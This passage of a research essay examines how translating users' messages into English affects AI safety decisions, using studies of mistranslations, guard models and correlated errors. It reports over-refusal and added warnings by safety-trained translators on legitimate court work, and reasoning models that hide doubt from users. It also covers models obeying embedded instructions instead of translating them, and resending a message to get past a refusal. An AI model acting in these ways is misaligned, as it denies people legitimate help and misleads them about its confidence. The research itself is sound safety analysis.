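The results in Zulu and Yoruba are impressive because the model had no LUAR training in either language, but much of what it learned seems to be which languages to translate. It called the translator for 80.3% of the Swahili questions that it could already solve reliably, and for 59.0% of such questions in Zulu. In Bengali and Thai it never called the translator for the questions that clearly needed it, though there were only 13 in Bengali and 12 in Thai. The best evidence that it can judge individual questions comes from Yoruba, where it called the translator for 61.3% of the questions that needed translation and 22.8% of those that did not.

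A model like this would still occasionally misread a request without noticing, even in a language it usually reads well. That could be a serious weakness for safety, because a good average in Bengali doesn't help a Bengali speaker whose ambiguous request the model misreads.

Kang, Kim and Lee also tried asking the untrained model whether it had understood each question, and translating the question when it answered no. On school maths this was no better than doing nothing (63.5% against 64.4%). In Zulu the score was 4.5%, although translating every question would have raised it to 88.5%. The model must have reported understanding nearly all the Zulu problems it got wrong.

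### Doubt that never reaches the user

Kang, Kim and Lee took the answers that GPT-5.5 had attributed to misunderstanding and had a second model check first the reasoning trace and then the final answer for explicit doubt about what the question meant. All four models often expressed doubt in the trace but answered confidently.

In one Swahili problem, a family adopts seven kittens. One of their cats then has three times that many kittens and the other has 12, for a total of 40. The trace from gpt-oss-20b includes two possible readings of one phrase, "drive home" and "bring home", and the possibility that the seven were adult cats. It also describes the wording as ambiguous. The final answer was a short sum that multiplied the wrong number by three and arrived at 55. It included none of these doubts, so a user who saw only the answer would have no reason to suspect a language problem.

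This also happens outside translation. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on questions they should decline to answer, for instance because information is missing. Reasoning models expressed uncertainty in their traces but then gave definite answers anyway. They were also worse at declining than the ordinary models they were built from. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that models showed signs of recognizing an unanswerable question but often did not say so in the end. Training that rewards correct final answers but not admissions of doubt probably contributes to this.

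A developer could monitor the trace for this doubt, but judging by the table of detectors, this works only moderately well. GPT-4.1-mini read the whole trace and reached only 71.7% on Qwen3-4B's school maths, and it barely beat chance on gpt-oss-20b, so some misreadings evidently produce no visible doubt.

### What a safety version would need

A correct maths answer usually means the model understood the problem, but a model can easily refuse a request it has misread. A safety version of these experiments would need an agreed correct decision for each request and a separate check that the model understood the request.

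A test could use pairs of requests for which the right decisions are known. For example, a Swahili question about killing mosquitoes becomes one about killing a person if a single letter changes, from *mbu* to *mtu*. A model would earn credit only by helping with the first and refusing the second, so refusing everything, answering everything or confusing the two words would earn nothing. Neuwinger and colleagues have built something similar, pairing harmful requests in 60 languages with harmless counterparts that differ as little as possible. Native speakers would still have to check the pairs, since experts disputed many of that study's "harmless" labels.

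Comprehension has to be tested separately from safety because a model can give few harmful answers simply because it doesn't understand the questions. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) scored the two separately in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Qwen3 32B scored 0.99 for comprehension in English but 0.08 in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored 0.92 in Yoruba. Some models responded to harmful Yoruba requests by repeating the prompt or producing unrelated stock phrases. Those replies are harmless, but they don't show whether the model would refuse a request it understood. A better test would ask the model in a separate conversation what the request means, such as what the user wants to kill.

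Results for prompts that use elaborate tricks to get round refusals should be reported separately from results for plain requests, because averaging the two would make poor comprehension look like safe behaviour. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) translated such prompts, many of them long role-plays, and its judge rated 99.7% of them as keeping their original intent. Yet Llama 3.1 8B refused 27.8 percentage points more of them in Bengali than in English. When it did not refuse, its answers were less harmful outside English, with an average harm score of 51 compared with 73 in English. The study concludes that the model follows long role-plays less competently in other languages, not that it behaves more safely.

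With such material, researchers could repeat the calculation from Kang and colleagues, using the share of pairs that the model handles correctly as the score. They would again insert a correct English version at the start of the trace and compare the decision in the trace with the final answer. There is good reason to expect a different split for safety, where writing the answer may matter far more than understanding the question. In maths, writing the answer accounted for 3% of the Swahili gap. But when Zhang, Yu and colleagues replaced Qwen3-8B's reasoning about harmful requests with its reasoning about the English originals, the unsafe rate hardly moved.

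An improvement after inserting the English would also be harder to interpret than in maths, because English can trigger refusals even when the model had already understood the Swahili. The comprehension check would help to show whether the English had corrected a misreading. If the model can identify that the user wants to kill a person and still gives instructions, misreading did not cause the unsafe answer.

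Detectors and training would need new labels too. A probe for safety should be trained on questions that speakers of the language have marked as misread, not on refusals that appear once the model has the English version. The people who score the decisions should also audit any automated judge. Aziz and colleagues did this for 600 answers and found that their judge's labels matched people's 92.5% of the time, but that it mislabeled other answers as refusals more often than it missed real refusals. That bias would make a model look safer than it is on harmful requests.

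A LUAR-style reward would count translation as useful if the model handled both halves of a pair correctly with the English but not without it. The reward would also have to allow for asking the user, which maths tests leave out. A model that cannot tell whether a message says *mbu* or *mtu* could ask what the person wants to get rid of. If that question always earned full marks, the model would learn to ask it every time, so asking should earn more than a direct answer only when the model would otherwise have misread the request.

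## How a translation error changes a safety decision

Most translation errors have no effect on safety. If a user asks in Swahili how to kill mosquitoes in the bedroom and the model translates *chumbani* as "chamber", it can still tell what the user wants. An error matters for safety when it changes whether the model decides to help, refuse or show concern, and a single wrong word can be enough.

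### Errors sorted by their effect

The table sorts errors by what they do to the decision. The messages are invented and appear in English for readability.

| Error | What the user meant | Pivot text | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm disappears | How do I pick my neighbour's lock? | How do I choose a lock like my neighbour's? | The model helps without question |
| Harm is invented | How can I kill the mosquitoes in my room? | How can I kill the man in my room? | The model refuses a harmless request |
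| A sign of distress disappears | I can't go on any more. | I can't go any further. | The model offers directions instead of support |
| The target changes | My brother hit me. | I hit my brother. | The model treats a victim as an attacker |
| The degree changes | My boss told me off. | My boss threatened me. | The model suggests calling the police |
| A negation disappears | I don't want to hurt him. | I want to hurt him. | The model responds to a threat that nobody made |

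A translation error that changes the target or degree of an act, or drops a negation, can make a harmful message look harmless as well as the reverse. For example, if a user writes "I threatened my boss" in another language, the model may translate it as "My boss told me off."

When a translation error removes the harm from a request, the answer is not always dangerous. With a replacing pivot, the model answers the English question, so a burglar who asks how to pick a lock might get advice on choosing one, which won't help him break in. The risk is greater when the error removes the user's purpose but leaves the question. If "Which pills will make my neighbour's dog sleep while I take it?" loses its last four words, the model may give a dog thief the information he wanted. The answer can also be dangerous with an accompanying pivot, if the model judges the request from the faulty English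 but answers the original.

### Two mistranslated test prompts

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* reports errors of this kind in MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful requests in ten languages. Native speakers checked some of the translations and found that, in Bengali, a request to hot-wire a car (start it without the key) had become a request to warm a car. In Chinese, "How do I roofie someone's drink?", which is about secretly drugging a person, had become a question about how to steal a drink.

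The first error removes the harm from the prompt, and the second turns a serious crime into a petty one. In another Bengali prompt, "drugs" became "medicine", so a question about drug dealing sounded like one about a pharmacy.

These errors arose in translating out of English, while an English pivot translates into it. They illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often a pivot would fail. In each case the translator got most of the sentence right but mistranslated one word that was slang or had two meanings. A translator working into English could make the same mistake with a Bengali speaker's slang for stealing a car.

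### Why a good average score can hide the error

Word-overlap scores change little when one word is wrong, and they can even rate a mistranslation above a good translation. If the reference translation is "How can I kill the mosquitoes in my room?", the mistranslation "How can I kill the man in my room?" shares eight of its nine words. A good translation, "What gets rid of mosquitoes in a bedroom?", shares only two. A simple count of shared words would therefore rate the mistranslation higher, even though it changes a question about pest control into one about murder.

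COMET is better at recognizing paraphrases, but it can also miss a change that matters. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) studies translations of social media posts. In one French post, the writer uses a vulgar expression to complain about being woken up. Google's Gemma 2 9B translated this as "a rough awakening", which scored 72.7. When told to preserve profanity, it wrote "a shitty wake-up", which scored 73.0. The scores are nearly the same, although a toxicity filter might depend on the difference in wording.

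The xCOMET score sometimes rises when translations get worse. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) gave a small Gemma model extra instructions for translating into Javanese. A language model acting as judge found that the translations got much worse, apparently because many were in Indonesian, but their xCOMET score went up, much as it had for the worthless Swahili translations in TAPO.

Averaging hides the errors further. If one sentence in a hundred loses the word on which the safety decision depends and its score drops from 90 to 50, the average score falls by only 0.4 points.

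A more direct test is to check whether translation changes the safety label. *CultureGuard* (2025) translated English safety examples into other languages and then back into English. It used a guard model, a separate classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, to judge both English versions, and discarded any example whose label changed. This would probably catch a mistranslation that turned "hot-wired car" into "warm car". It can't catch an error that the translation back happens to repair, and it depends on the guard model recognizing the harm. It also needs an English original, which a live Swahili message doesn't have.

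### Translators with safety training

A language model with safety training can understand a message perfectly and still not translate it faithfully. It may refuse, add a warning or tone the message down.

Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured the first two of these behaviours in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*. They took 100 passages about violent and sexual offences from Swiss Federal Supreme Court rulings and asked five open models to translate them between German, French, Italian and English, which is legitimate daily work for the court's staff. When translating into English, Llama 3.3 refused 5.4% of requests and gpt-oss-20b refused 4.4%. Gemma 4 hardly ever refused but added a warning to 41.2% of its English translations, and the Swiss model Apertus added one to 20.4%. Qwen3-32B neither refused nor added warnings.

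These passages were chosen for their severity, so the rates would be far lower for ordinary messages. But the rates are high enough to matter for people who report abuse or ask for help after it. If the translation call in a pivot adds a warning such as "This passage describes a horrific act", the model that makes the safety decision may treat the warning as part of the user's message.

Llama and gpt-oss also refused more often when the instruction was in the language of the passage than when it was in the language they were translating into. This favours writing the instruction in English when English is the pivot language. Refusals were also partly random, so a user might get past a refusal by sending the same message again.

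Refusals by older models can be arbitrary. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that a content filter blocked the sentence "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" for translation into Czech but allowed it for translation into Polish. Refusals can also affect some groups more than others. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hate speech so that it was no longer hateful. The models refused disproportionately often when the target was a nationality, a religion or a political ideology. Rewriting is a different task from translation, but someone who quotes an insult to report it could run into the same problem.

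Softening is harder to detect than refusal because it leaves a fluent translation with no sign that anything is missing. Nishimwe and colleagues found that Gemma 2 replaced profanity with milder words by default. They also give an example in which a football fan's joke about having "killed myself" after a boring game becomes "harmed myself". This substitution does little damage in a joke, but in a serious message it would make a suicide risk look less severe.

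Telling the translator to keep offensive language is only a partial remedy. With instructions that included this one, Gemma 2 sometimes invented harm by adding swear words that were not in the original. Llama 3.1 8B refused more often, with its highest refusal rate rising from 3% to 8% of posts. There is no good estimate of how common softening is. Wuhrmann and colleagues tried to measure it in the court passages but dropped the measure because their three judge models scored it inconsistently.

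### Following the text instead of translating it

A language model may also follow the text as an instruction instead of translating it. *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (2024) found that general language models handled embedded instructions worse than commercial online translators or language models trained specifically for translation.

This weakness matters more for a pivot than for ordinary translation, because most messages to an assistant are questions or instructions. If the model answers the mosquito question in the translation call rather than translating it, in the second call it judges a list of insecticides instead of a question. The model might also answer a harmful request in the first call, before making any separate safety decision about the English text.

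Reasoning models can drift from the task of translating even when the text contains no instructions. *Evaluating o1-Like LLMs* (2025) found that Alibaba's QwQ often explained a sentence instead of translating it. For a short Chinese sentence about a great scientist, its "final translation" was about how theories and models help explain phenomena.

A model can also mistranslate because it follows the developer's prompt too closely. A developer might add dictionary entries to the prompt to help with a low-resource language, and some will be wrong for the sentence at hand. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) tested this with nine models. Two Qwen models adopted the supplied meanings almost every time, even when told to ignore them. GPT-5.5 also adopted them by default, but it was better at ignoring them when told to. A wrong entry for *mbu* could therefore cause the same false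 refusal for every Swahili speaker who asks about mosquitoes.

The model may even notice the conflict and still use the wrong meaning. In an example from *Exposing the Cracks* (2025), a reasoning model was asked to translate a French idiom, and the prompt included a misleading hint. The model recognized in its trace that the hint contradicted the idiom's actual meaning, but it used the hint because the instructions told it to.

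### Dialect, mixed languages and informal spelling

People rarely write to an assistant in the standard language used in translation tests. Nishimwe and colleagues cite a French post that begins "Thomas stoplé", where "stoplé" is an informal spelling of *s'il te plaît* ("please"). Gemma 2 translated this as "Thomas stopped", which turned a request into a statement. Instructions on how to handle informal writing raised the COMET score from 63.0 to 68.3, but the model still wrote "stopped".

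Many speakers of Indian languages write them in the Latin alphabet, often without a fixed spelling. Shivaprakash, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Lost without translation*, tested whether language technology could recognize distress in such messages. They collected 247 phrases that speakers of 11 languages use to describe their mood. Most came from mental health professionals, and each expressed depression, a normal mood or one of two kinds of mania. Embedding models turned each phrase into a list of numbers, and a program sorted the lists into four groups. The grouping scores 0 if it matches the moods no better than chance and 1 if it matches them perfectly.

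| Text given to the embedding model | Score |
|---|---|
| Original phrases in Indian scripts | 0.002 |
| Original phrases in the Latin alphabet | 0.003 |
| English from Sarvam-M, a language model for Indian languages | 0.107 |
| English from Sarvam's dedicated translator | 0.114 |
| English from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.601 |
| English from bilingual psychiatrists | 0.616 |

The embedding models could not reliably identify depression from the original phrases. IndicBERT, an embedding model built for Indian languages, grouped only 31% of the phrases correctly when they were in Indian scripts. Labeling every phrase as depressed would have been right for 30%. Grouping was 80% accurate with Gemini's English translations and 81% accurate with the psychiatrists'. A good English translation can evidently preserve signs of distress, even in informal language, but a poor one loses most of them.

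The test does not show that chat models fail to recognize distress in the original text. Embedding models are much simpler, and Gemini must have understood most of the phrases to translate them so well. The sample is also small, with seven phrases in Telugu and four in Punjabi.

People often mix languages in one message, but the available evidence on the effects comes from artificial mixtures. *MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) tested six guard models on harmful requests in English and in versions that combined several languages. The scores below are F1, which falls when a model misses harm or flags harmless text. The last column gives the average score for single-language requests across all the languages tested.

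| Guard model | English | Mixed languages | One language at a time, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.7 | 45.6 | 36.0 |
| DuoGuard | 90.6 | 71.2 | 51.9 |
| WildGuard | 95.2 | 81.8 | 62.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.7 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| GuardReasoner | 95.4 | 93.0 | 85.1 |
| MrGuard | 98.2 | 96.7 | 96.5 |

Yang and colleagues compare the mixed requests with English and conclude that mixing weakens every model. But the last column shows that every model did at least as well on mixed requests as on requests in one language at a time, perhaps because a mixture still contained some familiar words. This suggests that the main problem is unfamiliar languages rather than mixing. For a pivot, the harder part may be translating a short but essential word from the less familiar language, such as *mbu* in an otherwise English sentence.

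Errors can also make harmless speech look harmful. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that current methods for making models less toxic can suppress legitimate dialect, mixed-language writing and expressions of identity. Mistranslating friendly slang as an insult would have a similar effect, because the model would then refuse or lecture someone who had said nothing wrong.

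### What a perfect translation leaves out

An exact translation can lose meaning that depends on context. In Kinyarwanda, *inyenzi* means "cockroach", but propagandists also used it for Tutsi people during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. "How do we get rid of the cockroaches?" is an exact translation of a question that could be about pests or people. A model given only the English lacks the word that might have raised the doubt. An accompanying pivot would keep that word, as would a translator's note.

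Translation can also hide which country's law applies. Distilling spirits at home is legal in some countries and a crime in others. The language of a question is a clue to where the user lives, and the model loses that clue when an English translation replaces the original. It may then apply the law of the country most common in its English training text, usually the United States.

For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali examined 30 perfectly translated prompts on which models had behaved very differently than they did in English. They found a cultural or conceptual gap in 12. For example, a Bengali prompt asked for someone's US Social Security number, which has no equivalent in some countries. In five of the 12, the wording also seemed less threatening or less specific than the English, or differed in formality. These prompts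 were unusual cases, so the share is weak evidence about ordinary requests, and the gap may not have caused the difference in behavior. The prompts were also translated from English, whereas a model that translates for itself works into English. In that direction, a Swahili request for someone's M-Pesa PIN would look harmless to a model that did not know M-Pesa is a mobile money service.

In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing how much perfect English can help. They built safety prompts around situations in African countries, including local ethnic tensions and political grievances, and had native speakers check them. The prompts were written in English, then translated into ten African languages, so the English versions lost nothing in translation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the answers for cultural understanding from 0 to 100.

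| Model | African languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.4 | 96.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.0 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 77.3 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.8 | 78.3 |

Llama scored far higher with English prompts, but three of the four models still fell well short of full marks. For Gemini, even a perfect translation into English would have added only about three points. The judge comes from the same company as the top-scoring model, which may have raised that model's score, and the English prompts also got English answers. Still, the scores suggest that models often miss local harms because they lack knowledge, which translation can't supply.

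Euphemisms for suicide show the same limit. Even with a perfect translation, the model might miss what "Soon I won't be a burden to anyone" implies. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) found that models handled explicit statements but struggled with hints like this, even in English. Explicit warnings in the prompt made them more sensitive.

*Language-Agnostic Suicidal Risk Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) provides some counterevidence, reporting that signs of suicide risk extracted by a language model were preserved in both Chinese and English. But Chinese has much more training text than Hausa or Igbo, so the result may not hold for those languages.

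### A worked example with 1,000 messages

All the figures in this example are invented. A service receives 1,000 messages, 50 of them harmful requests and 950 harmless. It uses a replacing pivot, and we first assume that the model always makes the right decision about the English it receives. A harmful request counts as missed if the model treats it as harmless, even if the mistranslation makes the answer useless.

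| | Translator A | Translator B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm lost in translation | 10% of harmful messages | 30% of harmful messages |
| Missed cases | 0.10 × 50 = 5 | 0.30 × 50 = 15 |
| Harm invented in translation | 4% of harmless messages | 2% of harmless messages |
| False refusals | 0.04 × 950 = 38 | 0.02 × 950 = 19 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 43 | 34 |
| Correct decisions | 95.7% | 96.6% |

With Translator B, the model makes more correct decisions but misses three times as many harmful requests as it does with Translator A. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would choose Translator B. With Translator A, the model refuses 45 harmful messages and 38 harmless ones, so almost half of its refusals are mistakes. Because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 19 to one, many people are affected even if the translator rarely makes a harmless message seem harmful.

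Real systems also tend to make one kind of error more than the other. Azime and colleagues found that in African languages, Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harm, while other guard models tended to flag harmless prompts.

Now suppose the model is less reliable and refuses only 80% of harmful requests when the harm is clear in the English. Translator A preserves the meaning of 45 of the 50 harmful messages, and the model answers nine of those. It also answers the five whose harm was lost in translation, so it misses 14 cases in total. With a perfect translator it would miss 10, because it would still answer a fifth of the 50. Perfect translation would therefore prevent four missed cases, and perfect judgement with Translator A would prevent nine.

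With Translator B, 35 harmful messages keep their meaning in translation, and the model answers seven of them. It also misses the 15 whose harmful meaning is lost, for a total of 22 missed cases. Perfect translation would prevent 12 of these, while perfect judgement would prevent only seven.

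## The argument that safety fails where translation fails

A model that translates badly from Igbo will sometimes misjudge requests in Igbo because it has misread them. The coupling argument generalizes this into an objection to self-translation:

1. The model bases its safety decision on the pivot text.
2. In self-translation, the pivot text is only as good as the model's own translation.
3. A model translates worst from the languages in which it is weakest.
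4. Its safety is therefore worst in those languages too.

If the argument is right, self-translation gives the least protection to speakers of languages that are already the least protected. But each premise faces a serious objection. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a bad translation leads to a harmful answer and not just a useless one.

### Objections to the premises

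A model that still has the user's message in its context does not have to rely on its own English translation. The small Qwen model whose Swahili translations became worthless during TAPO training must have used the original Swahili to solve its maths problems. A model may also decide before it translates, or reason safely and then write a harmful answer. The decision is therefore certain to rest on the pivot text only with a replacing pivot, because the model then has no other version of the message.

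Average translation quality is only a rough guide to how many safety decisions will go wrong, even though the pivot text is, almost by definition, only as good as the model's translation. A fluent translation can lose the one noun that the safety decision depends on. If the user asks about bombs, a translation that contains the word "bomb" is good enough, even if it is clumsy.

A model can be weaker at some tasks in a language than at others, but the third premise treats weakness in a language as a single thing. A model may be able to translate from a language long before it reliably refuses harmful requests in that language. In an invented example, a model refuses 98% of harmful requests in English, 60% in Swahili when it works directly in the language, and 85% in Swahili when it translates first. Swahili speakers are less safe than English speakers, as the coupling argument predicts, but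 they would be much less safe without the translation. So even if the argument's conclusion is true, it is not by itself a reason to abandon self-translation.

There is some evidence on the other side. *Translate, then Detect* found that translating messages into English before checking them for toxicity helped more in languages with more text available. This held for all four translators compared. If the same is true of refusals, translating into English first would help less in the languages that need it more. But the low-resource languages in that comparison include several Indian languages whose test data may be faulty, so the trend could be weaker than it looks.

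### A model that misreads a request may be unable to fulfil it

The main reply to the coupling argument challenges its unstated assumption that a model which overlooks the harm in a request will still understand it well enough to help someone commit a crime. A model with poor Igbo is more likely to overlook the harm but also less likely to give the user what they asked for, as with the burglar who gets advice on choosing a lock. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, found that poor translation limited harmful output in some African languages.

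The chance that a harmful request gets useful help through a misreading is the product of two probabilities:

P(harm missed) × P(request understood well enough to fulfil, given that harm was missed)

The table compares two translators with invented numbers.

| | Self-translation | External translator |
|---|---|---|
| P(harm missed) | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| P(understood well enough, given that harm was missed) | 0.25 | 0.60 |
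| P(useful help with a harmful request) | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled out of 1,000 | 50 | 48 |

The external translator reduces missed requests by 60%, from 200 to 80. But the number the model fulfils falls by only 4%, because the requests it still misses are easier to act on.

The second probability may rise as translation improves. A weak translator often loses the harm by garbling the whole sentence, which leaves nothing to act on. A better translator makes fewer such errors, so a larger share of its misses will be sentences it translated almost perfectly, losing only the clue to what the user intended. One example is the question about pills for a neighbour's dog, which lost only the words "while I take it".

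No study has measured this second probability, and the comparison depends heavily on it. If it were 0.25 for both translators, the external one would lead to 20 fulfilled requests instead of 48. If it were above 0.625 for the external translator, that translator would do more harm than self-translation. The example shows that a translator can make fewer errors without reducing harm much, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

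A replacing pivot lowers the second probability because the model can answer only the English version. Suppose an accompanying pivot, which also lets the model answer the original, raises this probability for self-translation from 0.25 to 0.50. To keep the overall risk at 0.050, the source text would then have to help the model notice enough harm to halve the first probability, from 0.20 to 0.10. A replacing pivot does not have this advantage if the error removes only the user's purpose, as in the question about pills.

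The formula leaves out requests that the model recognizes as harmful but answers anyway. Suppose it gives useful answers to a tenth of those. With self-translation, it recognizes 80% of harmful requests, so this adds 0.08 and brings the total risk to 0.130. With the external translator, it recognizes 92%, which adds 0.092 and brings the total to 0.140. The better translator now leads to more harmful help overall, because the model understands more requests and still answers some that it recognizes as harmful. The developer then needs to improve the refusals as well as the translations.

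The joint-failure reply is weaker still because someone who gets a useless answer can reword the request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 40% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may misread the same word each time, but a user who notices the problem can choose another word.

### When the misreading itself does the harm

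The reply works only when harm requires the model's competent help. Many users want nothing harmful, and a misreading can hurt them directly.

A model can do harm without understanding a message. If it answers "I can't go on any more" with travel directions, it fails to respond to the person's distress. Someone in distress may not try again after a bad answer, though a malicious user might.

A model can get a medical question wrong by mistranslating a single phrase. Suppose a parent writes in Swahili at noon that a child took medicine at *saa mbili asubuhi*, and asks whether the next dose is due. The phrase literally means "hour two of the morning", but Swahili speakers traditionally count the hours from about sunrise, so it means eight o'clock. If the model translates it as 2 a.m., it will calculate that ten hours have passed instead of four. If doses must be eight hours apart, it would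 then approve the next one four hours early. The answer would be fluent and well reasoned, and might show no sign of the mistranslation.

A misreading can also do harm when the model is an agent, meaning that it can take actions such as sending messages or changing files. In Swahili, *ufute picha hizi* means "delete these photos" and *usifute picha hizi* means "don't delete these photos". An agent that misses the two extra letters could delete the photos before the user sees any text. The model's competence makes the result worse, because a capable agent carries out the wrong instruction efficiently.

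Over-refusal also harms honest users. If the model refuses a question about mosquitoes, the user gets no answer and may not be able to tell which word caused the refusal. The harm could be much greater if the model mistranslates a question about leaving a violent partner as a threat and refuses to answer.

In all these cases, the second probability in the formula drops out, and the harm depends only on how often the model makes the relevant misreading. Suppose 1,000 people write messages containing a sign of distress, and the translators lose it at the same invented rates as before. Self-translation would fail 200 people and the external translator 80. Using the external translator would therefore fail 120 fewer people, although it made almost no difference for harmful requests.

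The coupling argument is therefore much stronger for honest users than for malicious ones. Tests that contain only harmful requests will miss most of the failures that affect honest users, because they count harmful answers and leave out people who needed help and got the wrong answer.

### Shared and independent errors

One remedy is to have a second system read the message. How much that helps depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. If each misses 20% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4% (0.20 × 0.20). If they miss exactly the same requests, both will still miss 20%, and the second reader adds nothing. For two readers with the same miss rate *p*, and a correlation *r* between their misses, the general formula is:

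P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.20 and *r* = 0.5, both readers miss the same 12% of requests, so the second reader provides half the benefit it would if their errors were independent.

In self-translation, a model can misread a prompt and misjudge its safety for the same reason. If it does not know a slang word for stealing a car, it will mistranslate the word and probably detect nothing suspicious when it rereads the original. Asking the same model to check its work is therefore a weak test. Qwen3-4B, for example, reported understanding nearly all the Zulu maths problems it got wrong.

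A model from another company may be less independent than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their companies and architectures differed.

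*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on legal questions. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models probably account for some of that loss, so shared errors may not explain all of it.

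Choosing models that differ from one another helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten tests, but the reduction was only 0.18 per 100 questions on TruthfulQA, compared with 4.3 per 100 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. On the harder test, they also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered and gave slightly fewer correct answers. This could be worthwhile in a safety system if a person handles the cases without a majority.

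None of these studies measured whether two translators lose the same signs of harm. But shared errors seem likely in low-resource languages, because developers have to draw on the same few texts. If those texts are mostly religious books and encyclopedia articles, every model trained on them will learn much the same vocabulary, with little slang.

Comparing two readers cannot reveal errors they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about groups of model judges, whose disagreements can expose an error that only one judge makes but not one they all make. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds the same limit when models consistently make the same error. It also shows that shared errors are sometimes detectable from the models' internal activations, but outside auditors usually lack access to these.

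### What a second reader adds

A second translator produces another English version, which a developer can compare with the first for differences in meaning. If one version has 2 a.m. and the other has 8 a.m., something is wrong, even though both messages are harmless. A guard model that reads the source text only classifies it as harmful or safe. It would correctly label the question about the child's medicine as safe, and the language model would still give the wrong advice. A guard therefore mainly defends against missed misuse, while a second translator can also protect honest users. Neither can detect cases where the translation is exact but misleads the language model because the model lacks local knowledge.

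A guard does not depend on the pivot text, so it can flag a harmful Bengali request even if the translator has turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". This works only if the guard processes Bengali well enough, so the coupling argument applies to guards as well.

*CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) reports the most encouraging results. Bansal and Mishra grouped 100 languages by how similarly an existing multilingual model represents them, then trained a small safety classifier on 13 languages chosen from across the groups. They tested it on six sets of prompts in 11 low-resource languages absent from its training data, including Hausa, Pashto and Javanese. Its average F1 scores ranged from 82.6 to 86.3, compared with 86.3 in English. This suggests that a safety classifier can learn to recognize harm in a language without safety examples in that language.

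However, the averages are weak evidence that the classifier doesn't flag harmless messages. One of the six sets, JBB-Behaviors, contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 66.7. The new classifier scored 78.1 on it in English, but only 71.5 in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai. The training data and test prompts in other languages were also machine translations. On one set of natively collected text, the classifier scored only 56.8, while a smaller version scored 69.4.

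Bansal and Mishra also tested the classifier on prompts in Indian languages, where it scored 81.8, and on English translations of them, where it scored 84.9. So a guard that reads the source text is not necessarily more accurate than one that reads English. Its value as a second check comes from making different mistakes from the English guard, which these scores do not measure.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard that rarely misses harm but flags far too many harmless prompts in some languages. The table gives results for the smaller version of the guard, which has 0.8 billion parameters.

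| Language group | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 22.1% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 1.0% | 16.2% |
| Arabic script | 2.0% | 22.9% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 1.4% | 22.5% |
| Indian languages | 5.8% | 68.5% |
| Southeast Asian languages | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The larger version still flagged 60.7% of the harmless prompts in Indian languages and 52.6% of those in Southeast Asian languages. The developers attribute this to limited training data in these languages. An early version was trained on other languages only through harmful examples, and it flagged even the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". Adding harmless examples in each language reduced the false flags but didn't eliminate them. The test prompts seem unusually difficult, since the same guard flagged an average of only 4.3% of harmless prompts on seven other benchmarks.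 Its error rates on everyday messages would probably be lower.

Other guards make the opposite mistake. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that models often fail to flag unsafe prompts in languages other than English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports an extreme case from tests on hateful statements without slurs or swear words. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard missed 8.6% of these statements in English but 77.1% in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. It also flagged fewer harmless statements in the Hindi test than in any other language, so false alarms alone would suggest that it served these speakers best.

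Larger guards did not solve this. Moving from the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion-parameter one raised the average AUC from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine of the 11 languages, but the AUC stayed at 0.54 in the romanized Hindi, barely above guessing, and rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic. Native speakers did well on the same statements. The guards were designed to judge requests to an assistant, not hate speech, so they may do better at their intended task.

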